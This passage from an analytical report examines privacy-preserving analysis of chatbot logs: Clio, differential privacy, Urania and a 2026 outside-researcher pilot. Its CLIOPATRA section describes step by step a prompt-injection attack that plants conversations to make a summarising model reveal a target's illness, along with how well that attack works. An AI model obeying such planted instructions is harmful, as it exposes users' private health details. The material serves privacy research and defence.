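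The law can also force a company to keep records that it would otherwise destroy. In May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve such logs, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that these users had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and says it has since restored users' control over their data. A research law could avoid this problem by covering only the records a developer already keeps, but researchers would then have no access to deleted ones.

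Every additional copy of a log gives thieves another target. If ten organisations each hold a copy, and each has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, there is almost a 10% chance of at least one breach that year. Having researchers view the logs on the developer's own computers avoids most of the extra copies, but an approved researcher could still misuse what she sees.

The evidence on the burden of sharing logs is mixed. An OpenAI witness estimated in 2025 that one engineer, working at a fifth of full capacity, would need three to four weeks to de-identify 20 million conversations. That equals three or four full days of labour, excluding computing and retrieving old logs from compressed storage. The legal conflict took far more of people's time. The News Plaintiffs counted at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences in their dispute with OpenAI over evidence by July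 2026. Clear rules about what to share would probably prevent some of those arguments, but a small developer might still be unable to afford the lawyers and security staff that the rules required.

These objections are much weaker against a law that requires developers to answer questions about their logs instead of handing over the raw logs. If a regulator asked every large developer how often its chatbot discussed self-harm with teenagers, nobody outside the companies would need to read a teenager's messages. But the regulator would depend on the developers' own counting methods, and two companies could report very different rates because they defined self-harm differently.

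## Can logs be summarised without anyone reading them?

Software can summarise logs well enough that nobody has to read the conversations, but most systems cannot guarantee that the summaries reveal no private details. The best-documented system is Clio, which Anthropic built in 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights. A language model reads a large sample of conversations and describes what groups of them have in common, so the company can share these descriptions with outsiders while keeping the raw logs. Clio protects users' privacy with several imperfect filters. Researchers at Google have built a similar system with a mathematical privacy guarantee, but its summaries are much vaguer.

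### How Clio works

Suppose the veterinary nurse asks Claude whether she should take her new antidepressant at night, because it makes her feel sick during weekend shifts. She names her practice and her suburb. Her conversation would go through the following steps, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024).

1. Software draws a random sample, such as 1 million conversations from one week. If it picks whole conversations, the nurse's has the same chance as any other. If it picks single replies and keeps the conversations they came from, a conversation with ten replies is about ten times as likely to get in as a conversation with one.
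2. A small, cheap model answers a fixed set of questions, called facets, about each conversation. One facet asks what the user wanted. The model's instructions forbid names, places and other proper nouns, so it might write that the user asked whether taking an antidepressant at night would reduce nausea at work. Other facets record the language or rate how concerning the conversation is from 1 to 5.
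3. Another program turns that sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a question about taking blood-pressure tablets in the evening would be close to the nurse's, and one about a broken printer would be far away.
4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, or clusters. It starts with one point for each cluster, assigns every sentence to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its sentences, and repeats until the groups settle. Suppose the nurse's sentence ends up with 640 others.
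5. Software discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. The nurse's cluster comes from 590 accounts, so it stays.
6. A larger model reads 50 random sentences from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of up to ten words, such as "Advise on the timing and side effects of antidepressants".
7. A model rates the privacy of each description from 1 (it could identify a person) to 5 (it identifies nobody), and the system removes those with low ratings.
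8. A model arranges the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start at "health advice" and work down.

The analyst sees the cluster's name, description and size, and can break it down by other facets such as language. The second step should have removed the nurse's practice and suburb, and her conversation now appears only as one of the 641 counted.

A few employees could still read it, because authorised staff have access to the secure system where Clio runs. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it also switches off the size threshold and the privacy check, and those staff can trace a cluster back to its accounts. They found and banned a network of automated accounts that was producing spam for search engines this way. It is a sensible use of the logs, but it means that users' privacy depends on the settings Anthropic chooses for each run as well as on the software.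 (A secure enclave, which hides data from the machine's own operator, could reduce that dependence.)

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the small model that answers questions about each conversation. The estimate assumes one short answer per conversation, so a study with ten open-ended questions would cost more.

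### How accurate the summaries are

In 2024 Anthropic's staff checked Clio's individual steps by reading samples of real conversations and the model's output for them. To test the whole system, they had Claude write thousands of artificial conversations in 15 languages on a known list of topics. Clio grouped these conversations without seeing the topics and then matched each group to a topic on the list.

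| What the team tested | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of single conversations | 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as possibly harmful | 96% accurate |
| Sorting into clusters | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | About 3% of conversations did not clearly belong |
| Broader headings | 1,094 assignments under 183 headings | 97% of headings accurate |
| Whole system, ordinary topics | 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 topics | 94% matched to the right topic (5% by guessing) |
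| Whole system, harmful topics | 19,488 artificial conversations on 18 topics | 84% matched to the right topic |

Accuracy on ordinary topics varied little by language, from 93% in Georgian to 95% in English. But Claude models both wrote and summarised the artificial conversations, which probably made the task easier than sorting real chats full of typing errors and changes of subject.

The tests also covered only what conversations were about. Researchers often want to know how the chatbot behaved or how the user felt, and Anthropic warned in 2026 against citing the 2024 figures to support findings about either. Its guidance describes four ways the clusters can mislead.

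One problem is that a model will answer any question, even when the conversation contains no answer. In Anthropic's example, a researcher asks about each user's attitude to running, and the model infers that somebody who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is stationary. The same thing happens with questions about harm. If a researcher asks what was wrong with each of 1,000 replies, and only 30 contained a real mistake, the model will still produce about 1,000 criticisms. The researcher can avoid this by allowing the answer "nothing notable", or by using a separate classifier to pick out the problem conversations first.

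Cluster names also tend to exaggerate harm. Anthropic designed Clio partly to catch misuse, and instructs the model that "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". Claude also tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. It can therefore label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". Claude might just as easily name the nurse's cluster "Provide unqualified advice on psychiatric drugs", which would alarm a health official even though the conversations were the same.

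Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, because requests overlap and the model words its summaries differently each time. The nurse's conversation might fall under "antidepressants" in one run and "coping with shift work" in the next. If the antidepressant cluster grew from 641 conversations to 800 between two studies, a researcher could not tell whether more people were asking about antidepressants or the cluster's boundary had moved. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to release, so some published clusters combine unrelated activities.

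Finally, each conversation goes into only one cluster. If the nurse also asked for help with an email about the rota, one of her two requests would be missing from the results. Anthropic estimated that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai covered several topics in May 2026. When staff checked summaries in 2024, long conversations of this kind were the main source of errors, and the model usually kept the more harmful request and dropped the others.

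Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains. This is good advice, but it limits what Clio can contribute. Clio was meant to find uses that nobody had thought to ask about. When it finds one, it cannot reliably measure how common the use is, so a researcher has to define a category for it and run a second study.

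### The 2024 privacy test

Tamkin and colleagues tested privacy by having a model rate the text of 5,000 conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. The share fell to about 1.5% after the small model had summarised each conversation. The rating model found no such details in the cluster descriptions, which are the only text an analyst sees.

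The result depends on the model that gave the ratings. The team tested that model on 1,237 descriptions, after inserting fictional private details into about half of them, and it classified 98% correctly. But an inserted name or address is probably easier to notice than a combination of details that are harmless on their own, such as the nurse's job, suburb and marathon.

### Why a size threshold is not a guarantee

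A minimum-size threshold hides small groups, but readers can sometimes work out what it hid. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations that a model has sorted by the user's frustration. The published figures are 70% "low" and 29% "medium". The system withholds the figure for "high" because it is too small, but the other two add up to 99%, so exactly one conversation must have been "high".

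Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm in itself, because the reader still does not know whose conversation it was. That is fair in most cases, but a developer that wanted to prevent it could withhold another category or round the figures to 70% and 30%.

Someone could also subtract figures in one publication from those in another, as with the six engineers' salaries. For example, a developer might publish a cluster's size before and after deleting one user's data. Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study, which largely prevents such comparisons, and says it would reconsider the risk if it ran several studies on the same sample.

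A large group gives no protection when all its members share the secret. A colleague who knows that the nurse's conversation is in the antidepressant cluster knows that the nurse asked about antidepressants, whether the cluster has 50 members or 5,000. A threshold also counts accounts rather than people, so one person with 50 accounts can look like a group of 50.

A higher minimum makes these problems rarer, but it also hides more of the uncommon uses that researchers may care about most. Clio already cannot show an isolated case of extreme misuse, because a cluster needs more than one conversation.

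### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces the threshold with a limit on how much one record can change what is published. The definition compares two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A procedure M, which turns a dataset into a published result, is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

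Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Pr means "the probability that", and e is about 2.718. A smaller epsilon (ε) makes the promise stricter. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, often 1 in 100,000 or less. If epsilon is 1 and delta is zero, any result is at most about 2.7 times as likely with the nurse's conversation in the data as without it. A colleague who thought there was a 50% chance that her conversation was in the data could be at most about 73% sure after seeing the result. This limit holds whatever else he knows, even if he wrote every other conversation himself.

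Developers usually meet the definition by adding random noise. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a log are about antidepressants. The developer adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and usually gives small values, and publishes the result, such as 1,001 or 998. The noise has to be large enough to hide any one person's contribution. Its standard deviation (the typical size of the error) is 1.41 times the most that one person can add to the count, divided by epsilon.

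| Most conversations counted per user | Standard deviation when epsilon is 1 | Compared with a count of 1,000 | Compared with a count of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 20 | 28 | 3% | 94% |

If each user can contribute 20 conversations, the noise barely affects the count of 1,000 but might turn the count of 30 into 2 or 58. The developer could use only one conversation per user, but would then lose most of the data from heavy users. It could instead raise epsilon to 20, which would bring the noise back down to 1.4. But that would provide almost no privacy guarantee, because the published result could then be up to 485 million times as likely with the nurse's data as without it.

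Each extra statistic also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the epsilons add up. Ten counts from the same conversations, each with an epsilon of 1, have a total epsilon of 10. A researcher who wants many detailed tables must accept more noise in each one or less privacy overall.

### Urania and the cost of a guarantee

Noise is easy to add to a number but not to a sentence, and Clio's designers thought it would be difficult to give its written descriptions a formal privacy guarantee. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), from Google, solves this problem by never showing the conversations to the model that writes the descriptions.

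Urania groups conversations much as Clio does, but uses a version of k-means with added noise. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips small clusters. It then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The nurse's conversation might yield "medication", "health" and "sleep". Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common. Another model then writes a description from those keywords alone.

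Anything computed from a differentially private result is also differentially private, so the writing model cannot reveal more about the logs than the keywords do, however badly it follows its instructions. Urania's guarantee would therefore hold even with a worse model, whereas Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions to leave information out.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio because Anthropic has not published Clio's code. Both systems summarised LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The table shows how many of the copy's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each epsilon total includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for choosing the keyword list.

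| Setting | Total epsilon | Share of topics that Urania captured |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The main cause of the loss was the noisy clustering, which produced about 3,700 clusters at the weakest privacy setting and only 300 at the strictest. Even the team's "high privacy" setting is loose by the standard of the worked example, because an epsilon of 5 allows a result to be up to 148 times as likely with a given conversation as without it. Epsilon limits only the worst case, and the actual leakage is usually much smaller. Still, a developer that insisted on an epsilon of 1 would probably get very little from the current version.

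A language model preferred Urania's descriptions to those from the copy of Clio 62% to 70% of the time, but when it scored the two sets separately, both averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. Urania's descriptions can also lose the subject of a conversation. In one of the team's examples, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The copy of Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. The team suspected that this kind of loss would affect human readers' judgements more than it affected the model's.

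Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation separately. If the nurse had 20 conversations in the data, the limit on what the results could reveal about her would be up to 20 times looser. Liu and colleagues left protecting all of a user's conversations together to future work.

Google has since applied Urania to real conversations in which people asked Nano Banana, its image model, to create or edit pictures (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, 2026). Other researchers are trying to recover some of the lost detail. *SHIP* (2026) points out that earlier methods mostly count each attribute separately, so a researcher could learn how many conversations were about antidepressants and how many were in Spanish, but not how many were both. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) tests a different design against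 a Urania-style one and scores the summaries partly on whether they add themes or causes that the released data does not support. A model can easily make this mistake when it has only a few keywords to work with.

### Attacks with planted conversations

Researchers can test a summary system for leaks by hiding unique strings in artificial conversations and looking for them in the output. *CanaryBench* (2026) does this and warns that summaries are most likely to leak when they quote the original text. But this kind of test doesn't cover deliberate attempts to defeat the filters.

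Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, designed an attack on Clio and tested it on their own copy of the system, not Anthropic's. They added an artificial conversation about a patient's age, gender, symptoms and disease to 1,000 real WildChat conversations. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn which of 47 diseases the patient had. The researchers repeated the test with 100 such patients.

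Suppose a former partner knows that the nurse is 34 and has been feeling sick, and suspects that she discussed an illness with Claude. The attack would work like this:

1. He writes a message about a 34-year-old woman with nausea, so that its embedding will be close to that of the nurse's conversation.
2. He adds prompt injections, which are pieces of text that a model mistakes for instructions. One makes the small model copy his message without rewording it. Another tells the larger model to state the patient's disease in the cluster description.
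3. If Clio's minimum is 50 conversations, he sends the message 49 times.
4. If the nurse's conversation joins his 49, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description that names her disease. If it does not, the cluster is too small and disappears.

The threshold that should protect the nurse therefore helps the attacker, because the cluster appears only when it contains somebody else's conversation.

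An attacker who guessed from the known details, without help from Clio, was right 22% of the time. The attack raised this to 34% when Claude models ran the system, or 39% when another language model helped interpret the summaries. With Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the figures were 71% and 81%. These figures include guesses made when the summaries revealed nothing. When the attacker answered only if a description named a disease, he got an answer for 17% of patients with Claude, and every answer was correct. With Qwen he got an answer for 65%, and 98% of those answers were correct. The paper's headline figure of 65% therefore comes from the Qwen version, which is the least like Anthropic's, whose instructions were written for Claude.

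The attack also becomes much less effective as the sample grows, because the planted messages are less likely to end up with the target's conversation. With Claude and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of patients exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a system that reliably exposes even 2% of its targets has failed those people, and that a privacy promise should cover everybody. They are right about the promise, but estimates of the danger should use the 2% figure.

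Across four families of models, the attack produced 163 descriptions that revealed a patient's disease, and Clio's automated privacy check flagged none of them. It gave 58% of them the top mark for privacy, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common facts. This is reasonable on Clio's own scale, since a 34-year-old woman with nausea and depression could be any of thousands of people. The description identifies the nurse only to someone who already knows a good deal about her, and the check cannot account for that knowledge.

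A reviewer might notice a cluster about one patient, so the team also tested a disguised version of the attack. The planted messages made Clio describe the cluster as requests to write a paper on the link between Covid-19 and the patient's disease. With Claude, the disguised version exposed 25% of patients, compared with 26% for the undisguised version. In a separate test on coding requests, the attack recovered a secret login key from 56% of conversations, but each of those users had asked the chatbot to reproduce the key exactly, which made the attack easier.

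Urania resisted the attack better. At an epsilon of 25, only 15% to 51% of the diseases that the attacker read in its summaries were correct, because the noise sometimes made Urania name a disease that nobody in the cluster had mentioned. At an epsilon of 50, 58% to 100% were correct. Kairouz is one of Urania's developers, so he has an interest in the comparison. However, the team chose a harder test for Urania by using the list of diseases as Urania's keywords.

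Annamalai and colleagues think similar systems at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are vulnerable in principle, but have not attacked them. OpenAI's may be harder to exploit, since it assigns conversations labels fixed in advance and publishes results only for groups of at least 100 users. No model in that system writes free text that could mention a disease, so an attacker would have to use subtraction instead.

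### How well Anthropic's answer holds up

When Anthropic prepared to share results with outside researchers, it considered whether an attacker could plant conversations. It judged the attack possible, but the effort "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker would not know when the sampling would happen or what the researchers would ask. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a huge amount of traffic, form a cluster above the minimum size, and pass automated and human review.

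Random sampling is by far the strongest of these reasons. Suppose a study samples 250,000 of the 50 million conversations users have during the sampling period, or 1 in 200. The attacker would need to plant about 9,800 messages to get 49 into the sample. More importantly, the nurse's conversation has only a 0.5% chance of being in the sample, and the attacker can't raise that chance. Annamalai and colleagues always put the target's conversation in the data. If the attack works 2% of the time when the nurse's conversation is in the sample, as it did with 100,000 conversations, the attacker's overall chance of success is about 1 in 10,000.

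An attacker who doesn't care whose information is exposed could target thousands of people at once. Annamalai and colleagues note that this might take millions of conversations, and that Anthropic reports abuse on that scale. But Anthropic alleges that the abuse came from Chinese developers collecting training data to copy Claude. That data would be worth a great deal of money, and it is hard to see who would go to the same expense to learn about a few strangers' illnesses.

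Secrecy is a weaker defence because the outside researchers know the question in advance and could plant conversations themselves or have acquaintances do it. Anthropic considered a malicious researcher who designs a harmful study and an outsider who plants conversations, but not one person who does both. This gap will matter more as Anthropic admits more researchers. Reviewing the results is an even weaker defence because the automated check missed all 163 leaks and a disguised cluster is designed to look dull to a human reader.

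Anthropic also commissioned specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the clusters it was about to publish. They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit, and they could not identify any user. They worked only from the finished clusters, so they did not test planting. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated the project's own wording. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which would also force an attacker to open more accounts.

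Anthropic's answer is therefore persuasive for a broad study with a large random sample, but less so for a narrow one. If only 500,000 conversations met a study's criteria and the study used half of them, the nurse's conversation would have a 50% chance of selection, and the attacker would need to plant only about 100 messages. Studies of one illness or one small language group are the most likely to be this narrow, and their subjects are often the people whom exposure would harm most. Fixed labels and noisy counts would be safer than written descriptions for these studies.

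### Versions that others can run

Anthropic has published Clio's method and most of its instructions to the models, but not its code. Independent programmers have written free versions, including OpenClio and Kura, so a university with donated conversations, or a deployer that wants to understand its own customers, can run the same kind of analysis without sending the text to another company. Google has also released the differentially private clustering software that Urania uses.

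Researchers can use these tools to try out a study on public data such as WildChat, where they can read the original conversations and check whether a badly worded facet is making the model invent answers. The tools do not give anyone access to a developer's logs.

Anyone who plans to publish the results should first test how well their particular model protects privacy. Annamalai and colleagues had small models summarise the same 100 medical conversations and gave them the same instruction to leave out personal information. The patient's age appeared in 2% of the summaries by Google's Gemma, 22% of those by Claude and 44% of those by Qwen.

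## What happened when outside researchers designed studies on a developer's logs?

In 2026 three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations and got results without reading any of them. The groups were free to publish whatever they found. But Anthropic ran the analysis and decided which results to hand over, and the groups could not check a doubtful label against the conversations behind it. A year earlier, OpenAI had worked with academics on a study of ChatGPT, but its staff kept control of the logs.

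### OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied whether using the chatbot affects people's emotional well-being. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined the logs of ordinary users with a trial on volunteers.

OpenAI's staff analysed the logs. They wrote 25 classifiers, which are questions that a language model answers about a conversation, such as whether the user was seeking comfort or whether ChatGPT had called the user "honey". The model first answered five broad questions, on subjects such as loneliness, and answered a more detailed question only if the answer to a related broad one was yes. It made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations. Nobody read the conversations, and the study kept only the labels.

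OpenAI attached the labels to account identifiers, so it could follow about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Most of these users rarely triggered the emotional classifiers, but a few triggered some of the classifiers in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI could also compare the labels with survey answers from about 400 users, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often.

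MIT's researchers advised on the survey questions but did not analyse these logs. They had a much larger part in the trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, and 981 of them completed the four weeks. Participants used ChatGPT accounts created for the study and had consented to the analysis of their individual data, so MIT's researchers could analyse the content of more than 300,000 messages.

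The logs and the trial gave opposite results on voice. In an early OpenAI analysis of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where people could not choose between voice and text, text conversations contained more emotional content. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want an emotional exchange tend to choose voice. An analyst with only the logs could easily have concluded that voice makes people emotional.

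The trial also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. It could not establish that the extra use caused this, because participants chose how far to exceed the required five minutes. OpenAI still attached its name to this unfavourable finding about its product, so a developer's involvement does not always lead to a favourable result.

### Was Anthropic's pilot the first of its kind?

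Anthropic (2026) believes that before its pilot, no outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The OpenAI study does not contradict this, because the MIT researchers worked only with volunteers' conversations and did not run the analysis of ordinary users' logs.

The claim covers only public studies, though, and a company could have made a confidential arrangement. "Run" also overstates the outsiders' role, because Anthropic's staff operated the software. It would be more accurate to call the pilot the first known case in which outsiders designed public studies of a developer's logs.

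### From proposal to results

The partnerships began in February 2026. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford University wanted to know how people divide work with an AI system. The Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford wanted to know how people feel while they use one, and METR wanted to know how much time coding agents save. Anthropic chose these groups because it already knew them, wanted their expertise, and trusted them to cope with any problems in the trial.

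Each group submitted research questions and a set of facets for the model to answer. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped word the facets so that its tool, Anthropic Insights, could run them. Anthropic says it checked the proposals for legal risk but did not steer them towards findings that would make it look good.

The groups then tested their facets on WildChat, where they could compare the model's answers with the text. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Stanford group labelled ten conversations by hand for each facet and compared their labels with the model's. At first, the labels matched 56% of the time. The team rewrote the instructions until the labels matched for every conversation, then tried the facets on 10,000 more conversations.

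After Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff approved the final versions, the company ran them on real conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford each got a sample of about 250,000 conversations from the Claude.ai website. METR's sample was of similar size but came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and included conversations from before and after a model release so that METR could compare usage.

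All the samples came from the Free, Pro and Max plans, which Anthropic offers to individuals. The pilot excluded the Team and Enterprise plans and customers who use Claude through the API, so it left out most of the use that businesses pay for. Stanford's write-up nevertheless draws conclusions about "the workforce". Many people use personal accounts for work, but the data would not include what a bank's staff do on the bank's Enterprise plan, where the bank may have its own rules for checking the output.

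METR's sample was also limited to Claude Code users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions this condition only for Claude Code. The case that users consented is therefore stronger for METR's study than for the other two, but its sample may be less representative, since programmers who work on confidential software are probably less likely to agree.

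Anthropic's staff read every cluster before releasing the results. The groups had about 60 days to analyse them and send Anthropic a first write-up. In August Anthropic announced the early findings and published the data each group had received. Stanford's full write-up is dated November. Anthropic's announcement still listed the Oxford and METR write-ups as unfinished, so their findings are preliminary.

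### What the three groups found

Shao and colleagues sorted tasks into four levels by how much damage a mistake could do. Copy-editing an email might be "ephemeral", the lowest level, while drafting a contract could be "high stakes", the highest. They classified 44% of tasks as "consequential", the second-highest level, and another 12% as high stakes. Legal and financial questions had the largest share of high-stakes work, at about 24%.

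Anthropic wrote in its announcement that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, which overstates the finding. The 56% applies only to conversations that contained a task the model could assess, and 34% of conversations contained none, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. That is still higher than the team expected from earlier research.

People directed the work in 72% of conversations, with Claude assisting. Claude worked largely or wholly alone in 18%, but in 59% of those about making slide presentations. Friction, such as a misunderstanding that the user had to correct, occurred in 49.7% of conversations, and users tried to recover in most of those. The team found that friction was often productive because it led people to clarify what they wanted.

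Users also appeared to rework Claude's answers far more often than they used them unchanged. But the logs don't show what users did after the conversation ended. Someone who copied a paragraph from Claude and rewrote it in a word processor looks the same as someone who sent it unchanged, and the team acknowledges that unmodified use is probably rarer than the data suggests. The data can also mislead in the other direction, because a user can ask for five revisions and then send the last one without reading it.

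In the Oxford group's early results, users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back more in those where it refused or disagreed. The group also found that feelings such as absorption and frustration occurred together in much the same patterns as in a separate study of web browsing.

These are correlations, and a cheerful user may well prompt a warmer reply. The method could also create some of the pattern, because a model rated both the user's mood and Claude's manner from the same text. If a conversation seems friendly overall, the model may rate both more highly.

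METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and compared that with how long it took with AI. Its early results suggest that newer models save users significantly more time than older ones. To check the method, METR compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers, and Anthropic reports that the two were correlated. The correlation is encouraging for comparisons between models, but less so for the size of the saving. If Claude's estimates were all exactly twice the true times, the correlation would be perfect, but AI would seem to halve the time needed for a task even when it saved no time.

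### What Anthropic altered or removed

Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described people breaking its rules, and withheld only material on how users had got around its safeguards. For example, it might release a cluster about people seeking advice on a prohibited activity but redact the cover story they used to get Claude to help. It gave the researchers a brief reason for each change.

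| Study | Clusters altered or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford (without the dropped facet) | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The percentages cover clusters from open-ended questions, which were the ones that had to be read. In all three studies, the affected clusters were larger than average, and in Stanford's they were more than twice the average size. The changes were therefore small overall but not limited to rare cases.

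Stanford's write-up describes Anthropic's changes to the data differently. It says Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations before sharing the data because they violated its usage policies. A reader would take this to mean that the data contains little or no misuse, but Anthropic says it shared the vast majority of the misuse it found. Anyone studying misuse with the published data should start from Anthropic's account, since Anthropic made the changes.

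The table leaves out the largest single removal, which was one of Oxford's facets. Anthropic dropped the whole facet because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading clusters, but it has not said what the question was.

Anthropic may well have been right, since the tool tends to find a problem whenever a facet directs it to look for one, but outsiders cannot judge. If a question exaggerates a chatbot's faults, the results are both misleading and embarrassing, and a developer would want to remove them for either reason. Anthropic could have published the question's wording, which would reveal nothing about any user, or given Oxford the clusters with a warning.

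Outside researchers' studies can also help Anthropic enforce its rules. When a study finds violations, the company passes the grouped results to the team responsible for preventing misuse. Few people would object if the subject were fraud, but a psychologist studying people who discuss illegal drugs might hesitate, even though the team receives no individual conversations this way.

### Labels that nobody could check

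Social scientists who doubt a label ordinarily go back to the text, but the pilot's researchers could not. Anthropic says its own staff do not read the underlying conversations either when they use the tool for research, but they have other ways to catch mistakes.

Anthropic says that its staff refine their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

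Another way to check the model's labels is to compare them with extra data. Anthropic did this in its own study of Claude Code, which overlapped with METR's proposal, using records that the software makes automatically. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. This kind of check needs no human reader, so Anthropic could run it on an outside group's facets and report the percentage.

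In an earlier project, METR was able to check its labels by reading some of the messages. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff. The method measures working time from the messages a person types, but when one coding agent starts another, the first agent's instructions can look like a person's messages. METR therefore read 100 messages labelled as human from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. It could not read a sample of messages from the pilot, where the users were strangers with a much wider range of habits.

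WildChat was supposed to make up for this, but its conversations are mostly casual and creative and only loosely resemble Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to Claude conversations. For instance, a question about who is leading the work might work well on requests for short stories, where the user gives every instruction, but fail when an office worker pastes in three pages of her manager's comments and asks Claude to deal with them. The problem was probably worst for METR, since WildChat consists of chatbot conversations and METR was studying a coding agent.

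Stanford's checks were also quite light. A model that labels only 74% of conversations correctly would still get ten out of ten right about once in every 20 attempts. The team reached its perfect score on the same ten conversations it had used to improve the instructions, so the score is weak evidence of how well the facets would work on new ones.

In the run on 10,000 WildChat conversations, the team instead measured how evenly each facet spread conversations across its categories. Several facets scored 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 (all in one category) to 1 (equal shares). These facets therefore did not give every conversation the same label, but the labels could still be wrong, because a model that chose at random would score close to 1.

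This does not mean that Stanford's main findings are wrong. Stanford found that people led 72% of conversations, and an error rate of 10% or 20% would not turn that majority into a minority. Smaller differences are less certain, such as the drop in the share of users who reworked Claude's answers from 60% on consequential tasks to 52% on high-stakes ones.

The pilot's researchers also could not follow anyone over time, because each study used a single sample from a window of a few weeks. They therefore could not have learned whether people grow more dependent on Claude. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had tracked the same accounts for three months.

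### The Imperial College audit

Before it published the clusters, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from them. It gave the specialists a written threat model, a document that sets out what an attacker might want, what the attacker would know and what would count as success. The version that Anthropic later published, which it had updated since the audit, lists four kinds of harm:

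- **Identity linkage:** showing that a particular person used Claude, or discussed something with it, such as their bankruptcy.
- **Attribute disclosure:** working out a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness, even if the data never states it.
- **Small-group disclosure:** learning something sensitive about the members of a small, recognisable group, such as a local congregation.
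- **Organisational disclosure:** connecting a recognisable organisation to something it has not made public, such as a planned product.

The threat model builds on the European regulators' three tests of anonymity and the British "motivated intruder" test. It assumes that the attacker has the most capable AI models available, can use anything on the open web, and knows how the tool works, the researchers' questions and the dates of the sample.

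An attack can succeed without finding any names. Narrowing a cluster to 20 real people could be enough, depending on the subject. Anthropic gives the example of 20 possible swimmers, who would be much less of a concern than 20 people who may have asked how to end a relationship. This is sensible, because a wife who learned that her husband was one of those 20 people could be hurt even without proof that he had asked.

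Anthropic does not count revealing facts about large groups as a harm. Anyone may learn from the data that some Claude users are looking for jobs, because that could be true of millions of people. Revealing findings that merely embarrass the company does not count either, so Anthropic cannot use this document to justify withholding them.

The Imperial team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credit, with more offered if needed. It did not identify anyone or find a breach of the threat model. The one link it found was to an open-source project. Anthropic did not count this as a breach because nobody could tell which people or organisations were using the project.

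Besides raising the minimum number of users in a cluster, the company plans to have the model copy less wording when it writes descriptions, and to run the Imperial team's linking method on future releases itself.

These changes would be more important if Anthropic opened its business logs to researchers. In the pilot, a cluster about a private tool was unlikely, because many unrelated users would have had to use it. But a company with 5,000 employees on an Enterprise plan could meet a high minimum number of users by itself, and the cluster could describe the company's internal software using that software's own terminology. Requiring a minimum number of separate businesses per cluster would prevent that more reliably than raising the minimum number of users.

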